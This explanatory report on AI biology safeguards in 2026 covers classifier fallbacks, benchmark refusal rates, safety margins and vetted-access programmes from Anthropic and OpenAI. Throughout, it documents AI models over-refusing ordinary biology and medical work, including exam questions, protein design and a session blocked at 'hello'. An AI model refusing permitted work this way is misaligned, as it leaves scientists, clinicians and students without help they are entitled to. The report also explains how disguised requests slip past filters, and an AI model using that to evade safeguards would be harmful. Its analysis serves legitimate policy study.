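For most people, a fallback is more useful than a refusal. Opus 5 can try to diagnose the vaccine developer's failing virus culture, unless its own safeguards also block the question, while GPT-5 would probably give only a general answer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that biology questions sent directly to Opus 5 do not fall back, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in biology.

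How much the user loses depends on how far the older model lags behind. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Each had 48 hours to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common early step in drug development. Outside laboratories made and tested the designs. About 27% of Mythos Preview's designs worked and about 23% of Opus 4.8's, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical in the field. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on one difficult target where Mythos Preview failed.

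Researchers can therefore do serious work with the fallback model. But if an older model is nearly as good at a task, sending people to it also withholds little from an attacker. The comparison covered only one kind of task and did not include Fable 5, so the gap may be wider on other tasks or with Fable 5.

Fallback is a particular problem for research that others need to reproduce, because it supplies a result from a different model where a refusal would leave a gap in the data. In a long analysis, one flagged search result could move the remaining work to Opus. The same prompt could also reach Opus in July and Fable 5 in September, because Anthropic changed the filter in between.

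IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that advises life science companies, recommends recording the exact model, the time and any fallback for every result, and repeating important analyses. Turning off automatic switching also helps, because users are less likely to miss a pause than a label. These steps would not make results exactly reproducible, because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even without a fallback.

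Fallback also complicated independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Fallback also affected Anthropic's own published scores. When the safeguards activated during most of its tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 completed the biology tasks, and Anthropic counted the results towards Fable 5.1's score. Anthropic acknowledged that this probably lowered the score.

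### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, not just more likely safe than dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains the idea for cybersecurity, states that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In August, Anthropic described the biology filter the same way.

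The margin gives some protection against both ordinary mistakes and jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and dual-use requests score 50 or more. These numbers are invented, but they show how the margin works:

| Where the filter starts blocking | Harmless requests lost | A dual-use request scoring 55, disguised so that it scores 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, no margin | Few | Gets through |
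| 40, small margin | Those scoring 40–49 | Gets through |
| 15, large margin | Those scoring 15–49 | Blocked |

With a large margin, a weak jailbreak might only get an attacker answers to harmless questions. But the margin also blocks those answers for ordinary users, even when no one is attacking the system. A more accurate classifier is the better remedy because it gives harmless requests lower scores, so the company can reduce the margin without letting additional dangerous requests through.

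### The August revision

Anthropic updated the classifier in its own products on 6 August 2026 and planned to extend the change to other companies' cloud services later. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to block, to describe permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

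In Anthropic's tests, the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, such as a patient's about test results, and biology lessons, such as a student's question about cells. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work.

The large reduction suggests that the original filter was imprecise. If the new version still catches the same dangerous and dual-use requests, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for questions Anthropic did not need to restrict.

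Total fallbacks fell by less, because Fable 5 also blocks requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects. IntuitionLabs gives the reductions by product. Dividing each one by 85% gives a rough estimate of how many of the earlier fallbacks concerned biology:

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Estimated share that had concerned biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat service | 67% | 79% |
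| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, for developers | 7% | 8% |

The estimates assume that biology fallbacks fell equally in every product and that nothing else changed. Even if they are only roughly right, biology caused most of the interruptions for ordinary chat users but few of those for programmers. Anthropic's launch figure, that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, was an average over all users, so it did not show this difference.

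The revision did much less for professional biologists. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic's help page also lists drug design. The company wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Some harmless questions still fall within the smaller safety margin.

Anthropic said the revised classifier still "generally" blocks dangerous requests but did not publish how many it misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 85% reduction weakened security. It had disclosed more about Claude Opus 4, publishing the share of several test sets that the filter blocked.

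IntuitionLabs mentions one outside figure, from a SecureBio test in which Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts. The guide does not make clear which model SecureBio tested, and one figure is not enough to tell whether the filter weakened in August.

Anthropic also said, without giving a number, that false positives are rarer for biology than for some other subjects. In its August post, it defines a false positive as a block on a subject that the filter is not supposed to cover. The filter is supposed to cover dual-use work, so by that definition, blocking an honest vaccine developer's question about virology does not count as a false positive.

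### Biology on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology limits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that research and development questions in the life sciences would still go to the company's Opus models. Anthropic kept the limits because the new model was better at biology than its predecessor, although not good enough to reach the next risk threshold. The announcement describes the 85% reduction as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower description than the one in the August post.

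Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity rules further, letting the public use Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in software but not to write code that exploits them. It made no similar change for biology research. Scientists who wanted the model's full abilities had to apply for Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

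Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still sends many biology questions to a less capable model, and developers still have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic said it could offer the model to everyone because of the strong safeguards.

In most of Anthropic's apps, flagged biology questions on Fable 5.2 go to Opus 5, even though Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which is more capable but has stricter safeguards. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how a laboratory method removes human material from patient samples before genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds but Opus 5 answered, so a scientist may get more help from the older model.

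### The case for the trade and the case against it

Anthropic's choice looks best when compared with delaying the launch. If the company had waited, no one would have had access to Fable 5. With the filter in place, biologists could use the model for other work and still had the Opus models for biology.

The revised filter arrived about eight weeks after the launch. Anthropic suspended the model for almost three of those weeks, from 12 June to 1 July, because of US export controls prompted by a cybersecurity report. Waiting for the better filter would therefore have deprived everyone of five to six weeks of use, a considerable loss. Blocking too much biology for a few weeks did fairly little harm and avoided a small chance of catastrophe.

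The choice looks worse compared with launching a more precise filter. Several weeks of work on the rules removed most of the biology fallbacks, and Anthropic could presumably have done more of that work before June. It would still have missed some problems, since it relies partly on users' reports to find a filter's mistakes, but it could have foreseen without those reports that people would ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

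The greater harm is to research. Anthropic believes AI's greatest opportunity to help the world is in biology and medicine. Its scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Most outside scientists could not use Fable 5 for the same work. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the result in a post quoted by pharmaphorum: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

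Critics can also point out that other models will answer blocked questions. In the test described on bede.im, a molecular biologist scored the best answers from two Chinese models that anyone can download at 85%, and Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test shows that blocking a routine question may send a scientist to a competitor without keeping the information from anyone. With only one question and one judge, it does not show that those models could match Fable 5 on the hardest research.

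A broad filter may also reduce the pressure to fix the problem, because a model that works for everyone except biologists can earn most of its revenue at once, while a delayed model earns nothing. Anthropic improved the handling of everyday biology questions within two months, but research questions were still going to Opus in November. Commercial priorities could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the problem, since harmless questions about symptoms are much easier to recognise than harmless questions about virology.

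Whether Anthropic should keep restricting research depends on how much more the newest model would help an attacker than an Opus model. The graders' time estimates in the virus research exercise suggest that Mythos 5.2 is well ahead of Opus 5.5. But in Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 82.6%. This weakens the case for restricting that kind of work on Fable alone.

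## What did life scientists complain about, and how often were harmless requests blocked?

The best-documented complaints date from June 2026, in the days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Users found that its filters blocked questions as simple as what mitochondria are, and in one case the message "hello". These complaints concern only the first version of one model's filter, so they are not evidence about the narrower limits of 2025.

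In independent tests, nearly all from 2026, some models refused no harmless biology requests, while others refused most of them. Fable 5 refused almost all of one set of medical questions.

### The thin record from 2025

Evidence about the 2025 models is limited. Most of it comes from the companies or from tests that outsiders ran later, and little comes from named scientists.

The clearest sign that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 customers were running into blocks is Anthropic's advice to Sonnet 4.5 users to avoid biology if their application did not need it. Anthropic would have had little reason to give that advice otherwise, but it did not publish how many customers were affected.

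*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests how well models carry out multi-step biology tasks that matter for biosecurity. On a DNA fragment design task, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without the new filters, refused nothing on any of the three tasks. The two models differ in other ways, but the filters are the most likely reason for such a wide gap. The refusals were not necessarily mistakes, because the benchmark covers dual-use work.

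OpenAI's limits instead led the model to leave out laboratory detail that scientists needed. Expert testers reported needless caution 25 times before ChatGPT Agent launched. After the launch, OpenAI acknowledged in a help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. It defended the friction as the result of a conservative approach to dual-use cases, but did not say how many researchers were affected or in which fields.

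Most of the problems probably arose in laboratory work. GPT-5 refused almost none of the 5,845 written medical questions it was given in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). Most were multiple-choice, so the model could not have avoided them with a vague answer either.

### Basic questions about biology

Reporters at The Verge and Business Insider tested Fable 5 soon after its release. According to Silicon Canals, the question "What are mitochondria" went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and so did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer.

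In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Either Anthropic had adjusted the filter or the filter's results varied between attempts.

Working scientists had the same experience. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, as quoted in Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026). *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) also mentions an unnamed botanist whom the filter interrupted during calculations about photosynthesis.

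Anthropic did not dispute such reports. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements. The day after the launch, a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict, as Claburn reported. In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly for questions of this kind.

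Most of these users lost little, since Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well, but the errors were avoidable. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) lists 144 prompts that a model should always answer, which biosecurity and virology experts wrote and approved by consensus. Some are plainly harmless. Others are "close-to-boundary", meaning that they ask for general or well-known information about a risky subject. A question about what prions are would fall into this group. A filter that reacts to alarming words will block many of the close-to-boundary prompts, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts in SecureBio's test.

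### The "hello" report and other trouble with code and data

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about it. When he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the filter flagged the first message of essentially every session, and the software switched him to Opus 4.8. In one session he had typed only "hello!". He noted that the model had received no code, files or tool results when this happened.

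According to hyrax.dev (2026), a company blog, Famulare reproduced the fault in six sessions in a row. Claude Code sends the model a long block of fixed text, including general instructions and tool descriptions, before the user's own words. He concluded that the filter was probably scoring this text. If so, he could not have avoided the block by rewording his requests.

Famulare called the switch silent, although Anthropic had promised to tell users about fallbacks. The likely explanation, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, is that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so people who did not read the log could easily have missed it.

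Other users reproduced the "hello" fault, so it was not limited to one scientist's account. But it is weaker evidence about biology than it appears, because Fable 5 also had filters for cybersecurity and for attempts to extract its reasoning, and any of the three could have misread the fixed text. A clearer case for the life sciences comes from the same bug tracker, where a user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

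Anthropic responded to mistaken blocks on coding requests mostly by directing people to reporting channels. In a statement that appeared on Hacker News, it asked Claude Code users to run a feedback command, app users to click a thumbs-down, and developers to file an appeal form. It said these reports helped it tune the filters, but it did not promise to answer them in time to help with the blocked task.

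Biological data can cause refusals too, even when the purpose is defensive. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. The test used 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items.

| Model | Harmless items refused | Toxin stand-ins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
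| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Sonnet 5 refused more of the harmless items than Opus 4.8 did and fewer of the toxin stand-ins, so its refusals were less well targeted. Refusing a toxin stand-in is not a success in this test either, because a screening tool has to read a sequence to flag it. Anthropic had not applied the stronger filters to Haiku 4.5, its small model.

### Ended conversations and banned accounts

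In spring 2026, some users complained that Claude Opus 4.7 ended their conversations about biology without any message. *Opus 4.7 Classifiers Are Silently Terminating Biology and Cybersecurity Conversations* attributes the reports to biology teachers, virologists and security researchers but names none of them and gives no count. The users said Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same material without trouble. Anthropic had not responded publicly by early May.

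This would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more believable because Weidener and colleagues measured a sharp rise in refusals with Opus 4.7 in the same month. These users also had to work out for themselves why the conversation had stopped, whereas a Fable 5 user who was blocked in the app at least got an answer from another model.

Account bans are harder to classify as complaints because the banned users have not told their side. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had banned accounts linked to several biological research projects. In one case from May, a scientist had asked Claude for help with a grant application to study the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, partly because it was not sure what the researchers intended.

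Anthropic said the scientists had evaded its controls on users in blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work, so it had grounds for the bans besides the subject of the research. A virologist who does neither is much less likely to be banned. But the case shows that Anthropic will ban a researcher without establishing that the research was meant to do harm.

### How often Fable 5 refused medical questions

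Individual complaints cannot show how common the problem was, since people seldom report the questions that went through. Okonkwo and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran Fable 5 on eight public sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. They published the results in July 2026, before Anthropic revised the filter. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of questions in six of the sets:

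| Question set | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA: US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA: questions about a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA: specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA: images of tissue samples | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench: diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Across all eight sets, Fable 5 refused 1,945 of 6,845 questions, or 28%. The figure falls to about 15% without RareBench. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the written sets.

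Most of these refusals had no obvious safety benefit. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe using only a published abstract it is given, so a refusal keeps no knowledge from anyone. MedQA consists of questions that medical students answer every year. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 of them, and all three of the other models answered 215 of those 258 correctly.

Step 1, the basic-science part of the licensing exam, accounted for 92.3% of the refused MedQA questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. Among the specialist questions with images, the filter also mostly blocked those about how the body works, such as the structure of antibodies or the electrical activity of the heart. It usually allowed questions about what to do for a particular patient. This pattern fits a filter that screens for biological mechanisms, which both attackers and medical students would study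 first.

RareBench is an exception to that pattern. In each case, the model is given a patient's symptoms and has to list the ten most likely diagnoses. Okonkwo and colleagues had told the model that it was supporting a specialist physician, and they suspected this wording had caused the refusals. They gave Fable 5 the 1,115 refused cases again in plainer words, and it still refused 1,011 of them.

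The kind of disease seems to have mattered most. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of one group of cases, made up mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused 48.8% of another group, in which it did answer adult autoimmune cases. Okonkwo and colleagues report these rates for the original wording, but the refusals across all the groups add up to 1,011, the total for the second attempt, so the rates almost certainly come from that attempt. Nobody has explained why a filter meant to prevent biological weapons would block cases of metabolic disease in children more often than others.

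A user could not have predicted whether Fable 5 would refuse a request. One group in RareBench includes three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Fable 5 answered two and refused the third.

Anthropic had said that refused questions would go to Opus 4.8, and Okonkwo and colleagues were also puzzled that none did. This was probably because they used the developer interface, where Anthropic returns a bare refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. A doctor asking the same questions in the Claude app would have received answers from Opus 4.8. The refusals were therefore a bigger problem for medical software developers than for app users.

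### Newer models with lower scores

Refusals also distort comparisons between models, and can make a newer model seem to know less medicine than an older one. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, but its overall score was 79.7%, far below Opus 4.8's 95.0%.

SecureBio has seen the same effect in its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests of biological skill into one score. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because developers have added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks. The tests cover dual-use abilities, so developers may have intended many of those refusals. The index still rises over time, even though SecureBio counts refusals against a model.

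A model's published biology score may reflect both its knowledge of biology and how often its filters block answers. Scientists could find two models with the same score very different to work with if one makes mistakes and the other refuses to answer.

### Harmless protein design

Protein design is closer than exam questions to the work that worries the companies, and it is also routine in drug development. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 harmless prompts about human proteins that drug developers study, such as one asking for a molecule that binds to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. Each has a dual-use counterpart that asks for the same kind of work on a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. The researchers gave every prompt to each model five times. As a check, they also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse.

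| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 refused one in three harmless protein design requests in a test that Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026. Because the model came out in late 2025, this result is some of the best evidence on how Anthropic's filters of that year affected drug research. Users in 2025 may have seen a different refusal rate, though, because Anthropic can update a filter after a model's release.

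Opus 4.7 was much stricter than its predecessors but no better at catching dual-use requests, because the earlier models had already refused all of them. It refused 23 more of the benchmark's 141 prompts than Opus 4.6 did, and 21 of those 23 were harmless. It was not more lenient than Opus 4.6 on any prompt.

On the benchmark, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused most dual-use requests and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. This does not prove that Anthropic could relax its filter without added risk, because the benchmark uses plain requests and Anthropic designs its filters to catch disguised ones too. A filter that separates plain requests well may be easy to fool.

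The chance of a refusal also depended heavily on a scientist's speciality, so honest accounts of the same product could differ widely. The four Claude models in the study refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme.

These figures cover only outright refusals and deflections. Across 18 of the 19 models, about 20% of the answers to harmless prompts were refusals, and roughly another 18% left out important parts of the task or sidestepped it. The second figure comes closest to measuring the complaint about missing laboratory detail. But Weidener and colleagues counted an answer as partial only if the model hedged openly, so a vague answer with no open hedging could have been counted as complete.

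Anthropic's help pages for Sonnet 4.5 had advised users to explain their legitimate purpose, but this may not help much. In a smaller trial with 36 of the prompts, Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions given to five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by no more than 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by between 27 and 87 points. The instructions described the model's role rather than a user's project, so the trial tests the advice only indirectly. Still, the result is consistent with a separate filter that makes little use of context.

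### Research tasks from published papers

Software agents now carry out whole analyses for scientists, and a test of single prompts may not show how often a filter interferes with this work. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) adapted 61 tasks from published research. In one, the agent has to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as developers of antivenom do. For comparison, the researchers invented 46 tasks that look ordinary but have a hazard hidden in the attached data.

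Each task ran three times with 16 combinations of model and agent software. Depending on the combination, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks from published research and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Claude Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. Nearly every combination refused tasks from published research more often than tasks with a hidden hazard.

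The filters seem to react to certain words. The tasks from real papers mention pathogens and immune evasion, while the invented ones avoid such terms. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (correlation 0.91), as expected if both kinds set off the same trigger. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks from real papers, and the model declined another 4%.

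In a second version of the test, agents had to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. In one of its two software set-ups, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the published-type tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to think about biosecurity may therefore make it more likely to reject ordinary research. GPT-5.5 and Grok also correctly refused slightly more of the tasks with hidden hazards, between 14.5% and 19.6%, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work.

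Wintermute and colleagues do not describe the 61 published-type tasks as completely safe. They accept that developers may reasonably draw the line differently, so the 40% refusal rate should not be read as an error rate. The comparison with the hidden hazards also needs care, because the researchers wrote those tasks to get past a superficial filter. Even so, a biologist whose published methods set off the filter has a fair complaint if the same filter would have let through a request that conceals a toxin.

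Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe how strictly a laboratory must contain what it handles. The gap between the two refusal rates widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. There were too few tasks at level 4 to judge. The extra refusals of legitimate work therefore most affected people who study dangerous organisms, including many virologists.

### Why a low error rate can still fall heavily on virologists

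When dangerous requests are rare, a filter can classify almost every request correctly even though nearly all the requests it flags are harmless. Suppose users send a company 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter catches 84% of the dangerous requests, about the recall OpenAI reported for its monitor in 2025, and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 84 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Apart from the recall figure, the numbers in this example are invented.

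| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 84 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,083 |

Of the 10,083 flags, 84 are correct and 9,999 are wrong. The filter's precision is about 0.8%, or about 119 false flags for every dangerous request it stops.

Catching every dangerous request would barely change this, since it would add only 16 correct flags. Cutting the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, because about 9,000 more people would get answers. There would still be 12 wrong flags for every right one, because dangerous requests are so rare.

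The 119 mistakes may be acceptable if an older model answers the flagged questions instead, but not if each flag leads to a ban.

The mistakes are also spread unevenly. Suppose 2,000 of the harmless requests come from virologists, and the filter wrongly flags 1,000 of them because they resemble dangerous ones. The other 8,999 wrong flags are spread over 997,900 requests, so everyone else has about 0.9% of their harmless requests flagged. The company can truthfully report that it flags 1% of harmless requests even though it flags half of those from virologists.

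Longer projects are more likely to have at least one request blocked. If each request has a 50% chance of being answered and the outcomes are independent, a virologist with five questions has about a 3% chance of getting all five answered. In practice the outcomes will not be independent, because questions about the same virus resemble each other, so some virologists will get answers to nearly all their questions and others to almost none.

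The same arithmetic applies to the companies' own statistics. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure was not a false-positive rate, and the company did not immediately provide one when Claburn asked. Anthropic later claimed that its false-positive rates are among the lowest in biology, which could be true even if virologists were having most of their questions blocked.

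## How could vetted researchers get fuller answers?

Life scientists can get fuller answers if they work for an organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI has approved. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers these organisations Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with fewer limits on biology. OpenAI offers them its ordinary models on special terms and GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life science research.

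Both companies promised this kind of access long before most researchers could apply for it. Neither has published how many organisations it has admitted or rejected, so outsiders cannot measure how much blocked research the programmes have made possible again.

### Anthropic's exemptions and the Mythos models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it let customers with legitimate dual-use work ask for an exemption from the new biology filter. Its staff vetted these customers by hand. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exemptions only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and secure access, gave as much protection as the safeguards they replaced.

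In September 2025, when Anthropic applied the filters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told customers in biological research to ask their account teams about joining an allowlist. This process suited a drug company with a contact at Anthropic much better than a university laboratory paying by credit card.

An exemption switched off a filter on a model that anyone could use. In 2026 Anthropic instead began releasing its strongest models in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for approved customers. In June it offered Claude Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, and said it would "soon" set up broader trusted access. It also gave selected biology researchers access, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

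ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Fable 5 became publicly available again when the export-control suspension ended on 1 July, but that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations.

On 27 August Anthropic announced that it was setting up a programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Five days later, when it released Mythos 5.1, it named the programme the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP). Members would use the new model with "safeguards designed for professional research and development activities", while Anthropic kept all its other safeguards in place. Members can presumably get answers on subjects such as drug design and virology but not on weapons work, though the announcement didn't list which subjects were allowed.

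IntuitionLabs described the LSVP in September as invite-only, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. By 9 November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and invited applications from organisations "pursuing beneficial applications" in biomedical research.

Approved laboratories pay the same prices for Claude Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A laboratory that sent the model two million tokens of papers and records and got 200,000 tokens back would pay $24.

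Privacy may matter more than price. By default, Anthropic keeps all Mythos conversations for 30 days to monitor them for misuse. A drug company might hesitate to describe an unpatented molecule on those terms. Anthropic is introducing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the data in their own cloud systems and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs there. Until it is ready, eligible security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data can use Mythos 5.2 under those agreements, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

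Security teams can apply for fuller access on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos, whereas Anthropic has presented the LSVP as a route to Mythos alone.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI promised fuller answers for vetted institutions in June 2025. It then created the Life Science Research Special Access Program, which it limits to "select institutions" that have service agreements with it. An institution has to ask its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and how it plans to use the models.

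OpenAI gives approved institutions "more detailed responses in dual-use areas", but it still blocks answers connected with weaponisation or other acute risks, applies its usual rules and monitors closely for abuse. This is OpenAI's clearest account so far of how vetting changes a model's answers.

A second scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is open to more organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can apply through an online form without an existing account or contract. They have to prove their identity and show that the applicant has authority to apply and that the research fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health work, laboratory support and supervised teaching.

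The contract leaves much of the policing to the customer. An organisation declares that it has:

- a way for staff to report misconduct
- basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks
- a named person who oversees use of the programme and watches for insider threats

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It also agrees to pay any costs OpenAI owes to others because of use that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can end access without a refund whenever it thinks safety requires it.

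The form does not specify which answers become available. The older programme permits more detail on dual-use subjects, so this one probably does too, but applicants have to accept the obligations before finding out.

Unlike both of these, GPT-Rosalind is a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April as a research preview for business customers in the United States. On 11 September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. The early customers OpenAI named were the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific.

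An organisation qualifies if it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse and limits the model to approved users in a secure environment. *Request access*, OpenAI's application form from the preview period, also required a government ID check for the person applying. Organisations had to give each user only as much access as the work required and withdraw it promptly afterwards.

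OpenAI later added a sponsored version for people who build defences against outbreaks and attacks. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* sets out the company's offer to pay for GPT-Rosalind and help launch tools for disease modelling, early detection, screening and similar work. Academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and mission-driven companies in any country can apply. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

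OpenAI also gave selected US government and allied partners access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which aims to cut vaccine development to 100 days when a new epidemic threat appears, also received access.

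These are the five programmes that life scientists could apply to in late 2026:

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations in biomedical research | Vetting, developed with the US government | Mythos with limits designed for professional research | Everything covered by Anthropic's other safeguards | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
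| Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety, security and intended use | More detail on dual-use subjects | Weaponisation and other acute risks | OpenAI watches for abuse |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations, with or without an existing contract | Identity, authority, purpose and internal controls | Ordinary models for approved research; no list of answers | Uses outside the approved application | Customer appoints an overseer and reports misuse within 24 hours |
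| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide | Public benefit, governance and security | A specialist model; no list of answers | Biological misuse, without further detail | Customer controls who has access |
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Teams building defences, worldwide | Qualifications and public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | As for GPT-Rosalind | As for GPT-Rosalind |

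### What a vaccine laboratory would get

Staff at the vaccine developer with the failing virus culture want a general explanation, a diagnosis based on their own records and a plan for the next experiments. Someone with bad intentions might also use the laboratory's account to ask how to make the virus more harmful.

| Request | Public user | Trusted access to a general model | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
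| Explain why yields fall | General answer | Full answer | Full answer, drawing on papers and databases |
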